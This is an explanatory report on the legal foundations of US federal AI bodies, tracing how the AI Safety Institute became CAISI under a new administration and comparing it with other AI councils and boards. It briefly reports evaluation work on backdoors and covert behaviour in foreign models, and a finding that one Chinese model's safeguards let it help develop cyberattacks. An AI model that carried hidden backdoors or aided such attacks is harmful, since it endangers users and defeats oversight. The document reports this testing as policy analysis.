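# Executive Orders and Statutes as Foundations for US Federal AI Bodies

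## How federal bodies are created and who can abolish them

The US executive branch consists of fifteen departments, such as Commerce and Defense, and far more agencies, bureaus, centres and offices, many of them inside a department. Congress created some of these bodies by law, presidents created others by signing an order, and department heads created many more under powers they already had. How a body was created matters mainly when a new administration wants to abolish it or change what it does. It makes little difference to daily work, since bodies of every kind can have a director, a staff and a budget.

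No statute specifically establishes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI systems for the federal government. It is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, and began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte of California, that would establish the center in law. Understanding what the bill would change requires knowing who creates federal bodies and how.

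### Offices and money

The Constitution provides for a Congress, a president, a vice president and a Supreme Court, but for very little beneath them. It mentions "Heads of Departments" but doesn't list the departments. Under the Appointments Clause in Article II, the president nominates "Officers of the United States" and appoints them with the Senate's consent, but their offices must be "established by Law", which means Congress has to create them.

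The Constitution's drafters knew of other arrangements. West recounts in *Congressional Power over Office Creation* that the British crown both created and filled offices, New York gave both jobs to a Council of Appointment, and the Articles of Confederation, which the Constitution replaced, left both to Congress. By September 1789 the First Congress had established departments of Foreign Affairs, War and the Treasury and the office of Attorney General. West argues from this history that the power to create offices belongs exclusively to Congress. That is one scholar's reading, but the Supreme Court used nearly as strong language in a 2010 case, describing Congress as having "plenary control over the salary, duties, and even existence of executive offices".

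Congress also controls federal spending. Under Article I, nobody may draw money from the Treasury without an appropriation made by law, and the Antideficiency Act bars federal employees from spending more than Congress has appropriated. A federal body therefore needs both legal authority and money from Congress, which normally provides them in separate laws. An authorisation establishes a body, its duties or the amount that Congress may later give it, while an appropriation provides the money. If Congress authorises $10 million for an office but appropriates none of it, the office has no money to spend.

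This still leaves the president considerable discretion. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), a legal analysis by the research arm of Congress, starts from the Supreme Court's rule that agencies have only the authority Congress gives them. Within that authority, the president appoints and supervises the people in charge, sets priorities, and decides whether to use powers that a statute makes optional. Congress also tends to give duties to a department head without specifying which office must carry them out, so department heads have designed much of the federal organisation chart themselves.

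The phrase "established by Law" in the Appointments Clause applies to officers, not ordinary employees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026), the Supreme Court defines an officer as someone who holds a continuing position and exercises "significant authority", for instance by making rules, enforcing them or presiding over hearings. A department can therefore hire scientists to run tests and write guidance without asking Congress for a new office, provided it has money and some existing legal authority for the work.

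It is less clear whether an order or a regulation can establish an officer's post. Several lower courts have accepted posts that an agency created by regulation, where a statute let the agency head appoint officers or issue the necessary rules. Other courts seem to require the statute itself to establish the post. The Supreme Court has not settled the question, although Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in a separate opinion that the president "cannot create offices at his pleasure".

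### Executive orders and memoranda

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to the executive branch. No statute defines the term or grants a general power to issue such orders, but presidents have issued them since Washington. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. Presidents have used orders to set up advisory committees, but an order cannot appropriate money.

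The usual procedure comes from President Kennedy's 1962 order. A draft order goes to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget agency, which circulates it to other agencies for comment. Three rounds of drafts are common. Justice Department lawyers then check its legality, the Office of the Federal Register checks it for clerical errors, and the president signs it. The procedure is optional in practice, since the Kennedy order sets no penalty for skipping a step and presidents have issued important orders without following it.

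An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down, Congress overrides it or a president revokes it. A president can revoke an order by issuing a new one, without waiting or consulting anybody. Richards gives the example of an order President George H. W. Bush issued in April 1992, which required federal contractors to post notices telling workers that they need not join a union. President Clinton revoked that order in February 1993, President George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and President Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009. Each of the three new presidents acted within a month of taking office.

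A president can reorganise or abolish a body that exists only by executive order. *The President's Reorganization Authority*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, states that a president may create, reorganise or abolish an office that he established, but may not restructure the executive branch in violation of an Act of Congress.

Congress can also cancel the legal effect of an executive order that rests on delegated power, but it cannot directly revoke one that rests on powers belonging to the president alone. It can codify an order by writing its content into statute, after which a later president cannot undo it by executive order.

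A presidential memorandum has the same legal effect as an executive order, according to the Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000), an opinion from the office that advises the executive branch on law. The effect depends on the directive's substance, and a memorandum also remains in force after a change of administration until a president acts on it. Some statutes, however, require the president to use a particular form of directive. The law on publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, covers executive orders and proclamations by name, except those that bind only federal agencies and staff. A president who wants less publicity may therefore choose a memorandum.

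Presidents use some orders and memoranda to delegate their functions. When a statute gives a function to the president personally, section 301 of title 3 of the US Code lets the president delegate it to a department head or another Senate-confirmed official. Every such delegation is "revocable at any time", so if a body's work depends on one, the next president can give that work to someone else.

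### Reorganisation plans, a power that lapsed

For about fifty years, presidents had a stronger tool for reorganising the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025) traces it to 1932, when Congress let President Hoover reorganise parts of the government by order, subject to disapproval by either house within sixty days. Congress renewed the power on and off until 1984, changing the terms many times. Under most versions, a president's plan took effect unless Congress voted it down.

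Presidents submitted more than a hundred reorganization plans, and most took effect. Many were minor, but some created large, lasting agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration in 1970 and the Federal Emergency Management Agency in 1978.

The Supreme Court removed the legal basis for this arrangement in 1983. In *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, it held that Congress cannot change people's legal rights through a vote of one house; both houses must pass a measure and present it to the president. Congress responded in 1984 with a law that ratified all the existing plans, which gave agencies like the Environmental Protection Agency a statutory basis after the fact. Congress also changed the procedure so that a plan would need a joint resolution of approval, passed by both houses and signed by the president. The *Reorganization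 Act Amendments of 1984* set a deadline of December 31, 1984 for submitting plans. Nobody submitted one in the roughly two months available, and the power has been dormant since.

Reagan, George W. Bush and Obama each asked Congress to renew the president's lapsed authority to reorganize agencies. The most recent attempt, the Reorganizing Government Act of 2025, would have revived it through 2026 and let a plan abolish a statutory programme, which the dormant version forbids. A House committee voted to report the bill in March 2025, but Congress had not enacted it by that December. Both houses would still have to approve each plan, but under a faster process with limited debate, so a revival would make bodies created by statute somewhat easier to close.

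### Departmental action

Department heads create most small federal units. The legal basis is often section 301 of title 5 of the US Code, which lawyers call the housekeeping statute. It lets a department head issue regulations for "the government of his department" and for "the distribution and performance of its business". Combined with the power to delegate duties to subordinates, this authority is enough to set up an office.

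In 1977 the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare used these powers to create an Office of Human Development Services, and the Comptroller General, who audits the government for Congress, concluded that the Secretary had acted lawfully. A federal appeals court has upheld a more powerful body, the Administrative Review Board, which a Secretary of Labor created to issue the department's final decisions on whistleblower appeals. No statute mentioned such a board, but the court relied on the housekeeping statute and on a 1950 reorganisation plan that let the Secretary delegate his functions.

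A secretary can generally reverse organizational changes made by an earlier secretary. In 2003 the Secretary of Homeland Security moved the Federal Air Marshal Service from the Transportation Security Administration to Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and in 2005 the department moved it back. Neither move took an Act of Congress. To close a departmental unit, a president need only persuade the secretary, whom the president can dismiss.

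The exact limits vary because each department has its own statutes. According to a Congressional Research Service report on the Homeland Security Act, for example, the Secretary may establish, merge, alter or discontinue units after notifying congressional committees, but may not abolish a unit that a statute established or requires.

A federal body that is easy to close may still be unlikely to close. The Secretary of Agriculture set up the Food Safety and Inspection Service by memorandum in 1981, and it still inspects the country's meat. The Federal Meat Inspection Act requires those inspections, so a secretary who abolished the service would have had to find someone else to do them.

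### Appropriations text and full statutes

Congress can also recognise a body in an appropriations act without passing a law to establish it. The effect depends on the act's wording. If Congress gives an agency one lump sum, the agency has wide discretion over how to divide it. If Congress appropriates money to a specific entity for a specific function, the executive branch generally may not reassign that money to a different entity.

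Appropriations can also validate a federal body whose legal origin is doubtful. In a 1937 case, a shipping company challenged an executive order that had moved the work of the Shipping Board, an independent regulator, into the Commerce Department. The Supreme Court treated three successive appropriations acts as apparent ratification because they had given Commerce money for this work and had referred to the order. The company objected that the references were casual, but the Court did not have to answer because a 1936 shipping law had by then described the functions as belonging to Commerce.

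So a line in an appropriations act can help show that Congress accepts a body, but it protects the body only briefly. Such acts usually cover a single fiscal year, and Congress can end the protection by omitting the line from the next act.

A full statute is harder to make and much harder to undo. Repeal takes another law, so both houses must pass the same text and the president must sign it, or two-thirds of each house must override a veto. A president therefore cannot abolish the body without majorities in Congress, but can veto its repeal. The exception is a law with a sunset clause, which sets a date when the body's authority ends unless Congress renews it.

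The leading example of a president trying to close an agency without repealing the statute behind it is from 1973. President Nixon's budget for the coming year contained no money for the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency that Congress had created, and the agency's head ordered grant recipients to start winding down. Congress had funded the programmes until June 30 of that year and had required them to continue until June 1975. A federal district court in Washington stopped the closure. It held that the agency head's responsibility for carrying out a programme "does not give him the power to discontinue that program". The Congressional Research Service relies on this decision but describes the case law as limited. The decision is one trial court's ruling, and disputes over reorganisation seldom reach a judgment, perhaps because few people can show the personal injury needed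 to sue.

### When a president and Congress disagree

Courts judge contested presidential actions using a framework from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman faced a steel strike and ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the nation's steel mills. The Supreme Court invalidated the order. Justice Robert Jackson wrote a separate opinion, now more influential than the majority's, that sorted presidential actions by how they relate to what Congress has done.

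- **Congress has authorised the action.** The president's power is at its greatest here, because he has his own authority plus whatever Congress can delegate. In April 2020 President Trump ordered the Secretary of Agriculture to take steps to keep meat and poultry plants running through the pandemic, and he cited the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct the supply of scarce and essential materials.
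- **Congress has been silent.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome depends on circumstances and on how Congress has behaved. In a 1915 case, *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.*, the Supreme Court upheld a president's power to reserve public land without a statute. Presidents had made at least 252 such orders by 1910, and Congress had never objected.
- **Congress has decided otherwise.** The president's power is then at its "lowest ebb", and he wins only if the matter lies beyond Congress's control. Jackson put the steel seizure here, because Congress had provided its own methods for seizing plants and Truman had used none of them.

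Jackson called the grouping somewhat over-simplified, but it shows why it matters whether a body is established in law. A Commerce Secretary who closed CAISI today would be using general management powers granted by Congress, and no statute would prevent it. If Congress established the centre by name, the same decision would contradict an Act of Congress. Congress can also legislate later on a matter where it was once silent, as it did with public land when it eventually replaced the implied power from *Midwest Oil* with a narrower, express one.

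### A function in law, a body outside it

A statute's effect depends on its wording, and Congress can legislate in at least three ways. It can permit a function, usually with the word "may", which lets an agency lawfully do the work or stop doing it. It can require a function with the word "shall". Courts have ordered agencies to carry out such duties, but the agency head commonly chooses which office does the work. Congress can also establish a named body. The law that created the Department of Homeland Security opens with the words "There is established", and another section does the same for the Federal Emergency Management Agency within the department.

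Congress can also assign a function to a particular body. In *Halverson v. Slater* (1997), a statute allowed the Secretary of Transportation to delegate certain duties to the Coast Guard, but the Secretary gave them to a different part of the department. A federal appeals court held that this broke the law because Congress had specified the Coast Guard.

NIST's existing AI mandate, section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, permits some activities and requires others, but it names no body below NIST itself. Congress enacted it in January 2021 and amended it in 2022. Under the mandatory part, NIST "shall" advance standards and guidelines for AI, support technical standards for trustworthy systems and for detecting bias, and take part in developing AI standards. The Director also had to work on a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, with a two-year deadline, and update it periodically.

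Most of the testing is optional. The Director "may" support measurement research and best practices on safety and robustness, including how well AI systems withstand attacks. The Director also has discretion over benchmarks, auditing methods, research agreements with outside organisations, and testbeds, which are controlled environments where researchers look for weaknesses that could make a system fail.

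The section does not assign this work to CAISI, the AI Safety Institute or any other named unit. A Commerce Secretary could dissolve CAISI, give the standards work to another part of NIST and still comply. A NIST Director could also stop testing advanced models altogether, because the section permits that work ("may") but does not require it. Even the required duties are worded so loosely ("advance", "support") that a court would struggle to say when NIST had failed to perform them. The U.S. Code's *Artificial intelligence* section in title 42 directs the NIST Director to "continue to support the development of artificial intelligence and data science", but it also names no unit to do the work.

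The funding authorisations have also expired. Congress authorised $64 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal year 2021, rising each year to $93.7 million in 2025, for a total of about $391 million. It set no amount for later years. Congress can still appropriate money after such an authorisation ends.

A bill that only repeated NIST's duties would therefore add little protection for CAISI. If a bill established the centre by name but made all of its work optional, an administration could keep the centre open and give it nothing to do. To protect both the centre and its work, a bill would need to name the centre and assign it mandatory duties.

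| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can undo it | Steps and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | President | Any later president; Congress, if the order rests on delegated power; a court, if it is unlawful | One new order, effective the same day if the president wishes |
| Presidential memorandum | President | As for an executive order | One new directive, in any form unless a statute requires a particular one |
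| Reorganisation plan | Nobody since 1984; before that, the president, subject to Congress | Congress, which has ratified the old plans by statute | A new law |
| Departmental action | Department head | The same head or a successor, often at the president's request | An internal decision, in some departments after notice to Congress |
| Appropriations text naming a body | Congress and the president | Congress, by changing or omitting the text | Usually lapses with the fiscal year |
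| Statute establishing a body | Congress and the president, or Congress alone over a veto | Congress, by repeal | Both houses and a signature, or two-thirds of each house; a sunset clause ends it without a vote |

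## What happened to the AI Safety Institute after the change of president

The legal basis of a federal body settles who can close it. A new administration that dislikes a body has other options, though. It can give the staff different work, replace the director or ignore the results. Durability, meaning how well a body lasts when the presidency changes hands, therefore has at least five parts, and a body can keep some of them while losing others:

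- Legal existence: a valid authority still supports the body, and it continues as the same organisation, perhaps under another name.
- Mission: the body has broadly the same purpose and tasks as before.
- Staff and leadership: the people who can do the work are still there, and they have a settled head.
- Money: the body can still pay for the work.
- Influence: officials or companies decide some things differently because of what the body found.

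Legal existence is easy to check, but influence is the hardest of the five parts to assess because it means guessing what people would have decided without the body's findings. Not every change is a loss, since a newly elected president may reasonably want different work from a government unit, and the unit may survive because it takes on that work. Still, anyone who wants the government to keep testing AI models for dangerous capabilities should care about all five parts, since a lawful and funded centre is of little use if nobody acts on its results.

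The AI Safety Institute still exists in December 2026, under its third name. It has kept its small budget and still tests models. The administration has changed the institute's stated purpose, its leadership and what it may publish, and needed no new law to do so.

### Why the institute outlived the order

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST under powers it already had, according to *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Many people think that President Biden's executive order on AI created the institute, because the two came so close together. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development and use of AI, on October 30, 2023, and his administration announced the institute within days. The order called for guidelines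 and industry standards on AI safety, and the institute helped to produce them.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The effect varied widely across the order's outputs. Finished documents, such as NIST's guidance on managing the risks of generative AI, stayed available because they needed no further authority.

A general freeze on new regulations, which Trump signed on the same day as the revocation, put on hold two AI rules that the Biden administration had not finished. Commerce had proposed one in September 2024 under the Defense Production Act. It would have required AI companies to report their plans to train advanced models and acquire large computing clusters, as well as the results of their safety tests. The other, proposed earlier, would have required cloud providers to report foreign customers who used American computers to train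 large models.

The rule for AI companies would have helped the institute by giving Commerce, its parent department, a legal right to information about new models. The institute itself could only ask companies to cooperate. It survived the new president's first week intact, but Commerce lost its best chance to make companies report.

On January 23 Trump signed a second order, directing officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind anything that did not serve "America's global AI dominance". According to ARI, career staff in this position usually stop taking on new work, wind down whatever the reviewers object to, and return to normal only once the new leadership has reaffirmed a programme. A revocation can therefore slow down a body that it does not legally affect. The institute had lost the policy that justified it, and ARI expected "intense scrutiny".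 Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) also described its future as in doubt. The institute then had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco.

The institute also had support from industry and Congress. ARI and a technology trade association had led a coalition of more than 45 groups, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, that wanted Congress to authorise the institute, and lawmakers from both parties had sponsored bills to do so. That support may explain the institute's survival better than its legal basis does, since a Commerce Secretary could still have closed it. In January 2025, ARI guessed that the new administration would, at the very least, rename the body to stress innovation and American leadership. The administration renamed it less than five months later.

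### A new purpose

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and he issued a new list of tasks. The centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still carried that list almost word for word in late November 2026, except that "SI", for super intelligence, had replaced "AI".

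The centre kept some of the institute's tasks. It makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and runs unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security. The page limits these tests to "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The institute began this kind of work in August 2024, when it signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI.

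Other tasks reflect the new administration's priorities. The centre compares American systems with those of adversaries and looks for backdoors and other covert behaviour in foreign models. It also represents the United States abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and works with other NIST staff to secure American dominance of international standards. The unit, whose job under Biden was to help make AI safe and trustworthy, is now also expected to help American companies beat foreign competitors.

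America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, added to the list. The plan came out of Trump's order of January 23. According to the order's text, as CounselStack reproduces it, the president's advisers on science, AI and national security had 180 days to write one. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the government's website for the plan, presents AI as a race for global dominance and groups the policies under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Several of those policies gave work to CAISI:

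- test the most advanced AI systems for national security risks, together with their developers and with agencies that know about biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats;
- assess the danger of backdoors and foreign influence where adversaries' AI systems are in use in the American economy and its critical infrastructure;
- study Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish the results where appropriate;
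- help other agencies to evaluate AI systems, including through meetings at least twice a year;
- work with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, on understanding and controlling the behaviour of AI systems.

This was a better outcome than the institute's supporters had feared in January. Executive Order 14110 had not named the institute, but a presidential plan named its successor and gave it a long list of tasks, several of them recognisable as AI safety work. Because the plan is a policy document, however, Trump or a later president can drop any of these tasks without having to revoke an order.

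How much the daily work changed is less clear. NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI in a March 2026 presentation: spreading the use of AI through the economy, shaping the international environment in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None is clearly about whether an American model might be dangerous, although secure deployment could cover it. But the list comes from one introductory slide, which is weak evidence of CAISI's daily work, and CAISI was testing American models at the time.

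Its published work focused largely on China and on practical help for other agencies. The news list on NIST's website includes an April 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying, evaluate AI systems before agencies purchase them. It also includes a joint exercise with the UK's AI Security Institute, so the older partnerships had not ended.

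### Staff and directors

The first threat to the institute was the loss of its staff. Its founding director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. Later that month, Axios and other outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss up to about 500 probationary employees, and that the institute would be among the worst hit. Probationary employees are usually in their first year or two in a post and have few protections against dismissal. Nearly all of the institute's staff were probationary because it was only fifteen months old.

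CAISI still had a working team after the change of president. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes a small office with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team and had joined the institute under Biden, was still its head of AI safety. Two people familiar with the office told Transformer that its testing and research were continuing much as before.

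The director's job has been far less stable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department put Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in charge of CAISI. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Removing him was easy because the director of a departmental unit like CAISI does not need Senate confirmation, so no one had to defend the appointment or the removal at a hearing.

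Burns's successor, Chris Fall, lasted about three months. He resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while keeping his existing job, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and had lost other staff. The same story put its budget at $10 million a year, so of the things the centre's durability depends on, funding has changed least.

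### What the centre may publish

In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published the results of joint tests on a new Anthropic model and then a new OpenAI model, each around the time of its release. Outsiders could read how the government had tested the models and what it had found. In 2026 the administration cut off public access to much of this kind of information.

The first step came in May, when CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that the agreements allow testing before and after a model's release, and that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the three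 new agreements, without explanation. The public no longer had an official account of the terms, but there is no sign that the agreements ended, and the testing continued.

In June the administration reportedly went further, directing CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report that relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. By August members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing the reports.

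Later coverage has tended to overstate the halt. ABC News carried the claim that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", but on July 17, five weeks after the Journal's report, NIST published the *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which gives detailed findings on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) at its release. It rated the model's overall abilities as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from about six months earlier. It also found that the model's safeguards let it help users develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models did.

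So the centre could still publish a capability report on a Chinese model. Most likely the halt covers only American companies' models, or at least their unreleased ones, though the administration may have approved this report as an exception. Either way, a reader in late 2026 could learn more from the US government about the dangers of a Chinese model than about those of the latest American ones.

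Some secrecy is defensible, since a detailed report on how well a model can find software flaws may help attackers, and companies may share more with a tester that doesn't publish its findings. But publication was the centre's main source of independent influence, because it cannot order companies to do anything. An unpublished warning only works if the few officials who see it choose to act.

### Whether anyone listened

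The clearest test so far came in June 2026, when the government imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). CAISI exists to help answer questions such as whether a model is dangerous enough to restrict. Its parent, the Commerce Department, made the formal decision.

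Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Fall received a briefing on its technical capabilities. In Transformer's account, this made little difference to the outcome, which depended on a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and the former AI adviser David Sacks. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials afterwards, but Bessent and Wiles were the ones who pressed Commerce to work with the company on restoring access. CAISI also had only a minor role in the decision to delay, and then approve, OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

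Transformer favours a stronger CAISI, and accounts of who influenced whom inside a White House are always partly guesswork. A bigger problem is that the Biden administration never faced a comparable decision about a model while the institute existed, so nobody knows whether it would have listened to the institute more. The evidence supports the claim that CAISI had little influence in mid-2026, but does not show that the change of president reduced its influence.

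CAISI can be roughly compared with the British institute, which also has no direct regulatory powers but seems to have earned more influence. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both described several weaknesses that the British testers had discovered, but none that CAISI had discovered. Companies choose what to disclose in these documents, so CAISI may have found things that nobody has published. To explain the British institute's influence, Transformer points to its larger budget and staff and its close ties with the rest of government. The institute's chief technology officer, for example, also advises the prime minister on AI.

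Other departments have taken the lead in Washington. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order from June 2026, puts the Treasury, War and Homeland Security secretaries in charge of its section on advanced models and has them consult Commerce, through NIST. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing such models in August, but had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. CAISI has a part in that framework, and Transformer had heard that it would be a "crucial" one, but this is difficult to judge without the text.

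### The position in December 2026

The centre got its third name around the end of September 2026. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), an opinion article, links the change to an executive order he signed that month. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), was first published in 2017 and last edited on September 30, 2026, with the new wording. By October 12 news agencies were calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The term has since spread through the federal government, although Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts find it more aspirational than accurate.

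This second renaming, in 2026, seems to matter less than the first, in 2025, because only the first came with a new list of tasks. The bills that Congress took up in the summer still use the name CAISI, which remains more familiar.

A change in who directs the centre is more important. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns was removed. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce had shown that the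 centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were being made.

The Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November describes a looser arrangement. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. All of these accounts rely on anonymous officials and may describe different stages of one plan. Legally, the centre is still a Commerce unit inside NIST, and NIST's director is still its acting director.

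People disagree about whether this is good for the centre. Critics fear that political staff will soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right. CAISI's trouble in June was that the people making the decision weren't listening to it. An office that works for Kratsios and Cairncross has a better chance of being heard, but it is also less likely to tell the public something that the White House would prefer to keep quiet.

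The centre continues to produce technical guidance. NIST's news list in early December included new practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI systems, and a draft on measuring "uplift", which in this field usually means how much a system improves a person's ability to do something harmful. The centre is taking public comments on the draft until February 22, 2027, so NIST probably does not plan to close the centre soon.

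### Other AI bodies that faced the same transition

The institute was one of several federal AI bodies that existed on January 20, 2025. The others had different legal foundations, which allows a small natural comparison, but the comparison is messy because the bodies also did different jobs.

Section 12 of Executive Order 14110 established the White House AI Council, a group of senior officials who coordinated the order's assignments. The council had no other legal basis, so it lost its authority when Trump revoked the order. Trump's order of January 23 assigned AI policy planning to his own advisers, including a new special adviser for AI and crypto.

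Biden's order directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to create an AI Safety and Security Board. In 2024 the department recruited 22 members, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft, to give advice on AI in critical infrastructure. The order specified that the Secretary should use section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which lets the department set up advisory committees. The board therefore also had a basis in the department's own powers, and could in principle have outlived the order, as the AI Safety Institute did. But in the first days of the new administration, the acting secretary ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, citing the misuse of resources. The board and the institute had similarly little legal protection, but only Homeland Security's new leadership wanted to clear out what it had inherited.

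Two further creations of Biden's order survived because the new administration found them useful. The first is a council of agencies' chief AI officers, which the order had directed the Office of Management and Budget to convene. The budget office kept the council in its new guidance on the government's use of AI in April 2025, and the Action Plan in July called for making it the main forum for coordinating agencies' adoption of AI. The second, a programme rather than a body, is the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, through which the National Science Foundation gives researchers access to computing power and data. ARI thought in January 2025 that the pilot might stop taking new projects, but the Action Plan proposed building a permanent operation out of it.

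Congress provided for two other bodies in the January 2021 law that also gave NIST its AI mandate, so revoking Biden's order had no legal effect on either. They are the National AI Initiative Office, in the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the National AI Advisory Committee, which the Commerce Secretary appoints. The first Trump administration opened the office in January 2021, days before leaving, and Biden kept both the office and its director, Lynne Parker, who stayed until 2022.

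Both bodies are legally secure, but it is unclear how active either has been since January 2025. The signs for the office are not encouraging. Congress told the office to coordinate federal work on AI, but Biden largely did this through his AI Council and Trump through his advisers. The order of January 23 listed the officials who were to write the Action Plan and did not mention the office. The office launched AI.gov in 2021, but the site now promotes *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, and its main menu offers the plan, AI education and a "Presidential Challenge". Politico, in a list that Transformer repeats, named the seven officials who took part in the first discussions about Mythos, and none of them held a post in the office. The Commerce Secretary appoints the advisory committee's members, so the committee could lose all its members without being abolished.

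| Body or programme | Legal basis in January 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| White House AI Council | Executive Order 14110 | Ended with the order; the president's advisers took over its role |
| Chief AI officers' council | Executive Order 14110 | Kept by the budget office under new guidance in April 2025 |
| National AI Research Resource pilot | Executive Order 14110, run by the National Science Foundation | Continued, with support from the Action Plan |
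| Homeland Security AI Safety and Security Board | Executive Order 14110 and the department's own powers | Lost all its members in January 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | Commerce's own powers | Continued under two new names, with a new purpose, unstable leadership and limits on publishing |
| National AI Initiative Office | Statute | Still in law; its current activity is unclear |
| National AI Advisory Committee | Statute | Still in law; its current activity is unclear |

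Of the five bodies without a statute, three continue and two do not. The new administration's opinion of each body explains this split better than the document that created it. The two statutory bodies kept their place in law whatever the administration thought of them, which is an advantage if a later president wants to revive them. But CAISI, which has no statute, has been much more visible than either since 2025. It had a capable staff, and companies were willing to let it test their models.

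## Whether agencies created by statute last longer: the historical evidence

Seven AI bodies going through one change of president are too few to show how much a statute helps a body last, but Congress, presidents and department heads have created and closed hundreds of other US agencies since the Second World War. In the main dataset on these agencies, those that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end in any given year as those that the executive branch created.

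Congress tends to pass laws for agencies that already have a good deal of support, and those agencies would probably have lasted longer anyway. None of the main studies fully separates the effect of the law from the effect of that support, so they don't establish that a statute by itself halves the risk of termination.

### How annual risks add up

Political scientists often measure survival with a hazard rate, the chance that an agency ends during a given year if it has lasted until then. Small annual risks build up. An agency with a constant hazard of 2% has about an 85% chance of lasting eight years, or two presidential terms (0.98 to the eighth power). Doubling the hazard to 4% lowers that chance to about 72%. Over fifty years, the chance of survival is 36% with a 2% hazard and 13% with a 4% hazard.

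An agency's risk of being closed rises when its opponents take office and also varies with its age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, start from the idea that creating an agency is a gamble, since it may bungle its work or defy the politicians who set it up, while closing one is costly and hard to reverse. Politicians therefore have a reason to wait and see how a new agency performs. The data fit a pattern in which the risk of closure is low at first, rises for some years and then falls. CAISI is only three years old, so its survival so far is weak evidence that it will last.

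### Agencies since 1946

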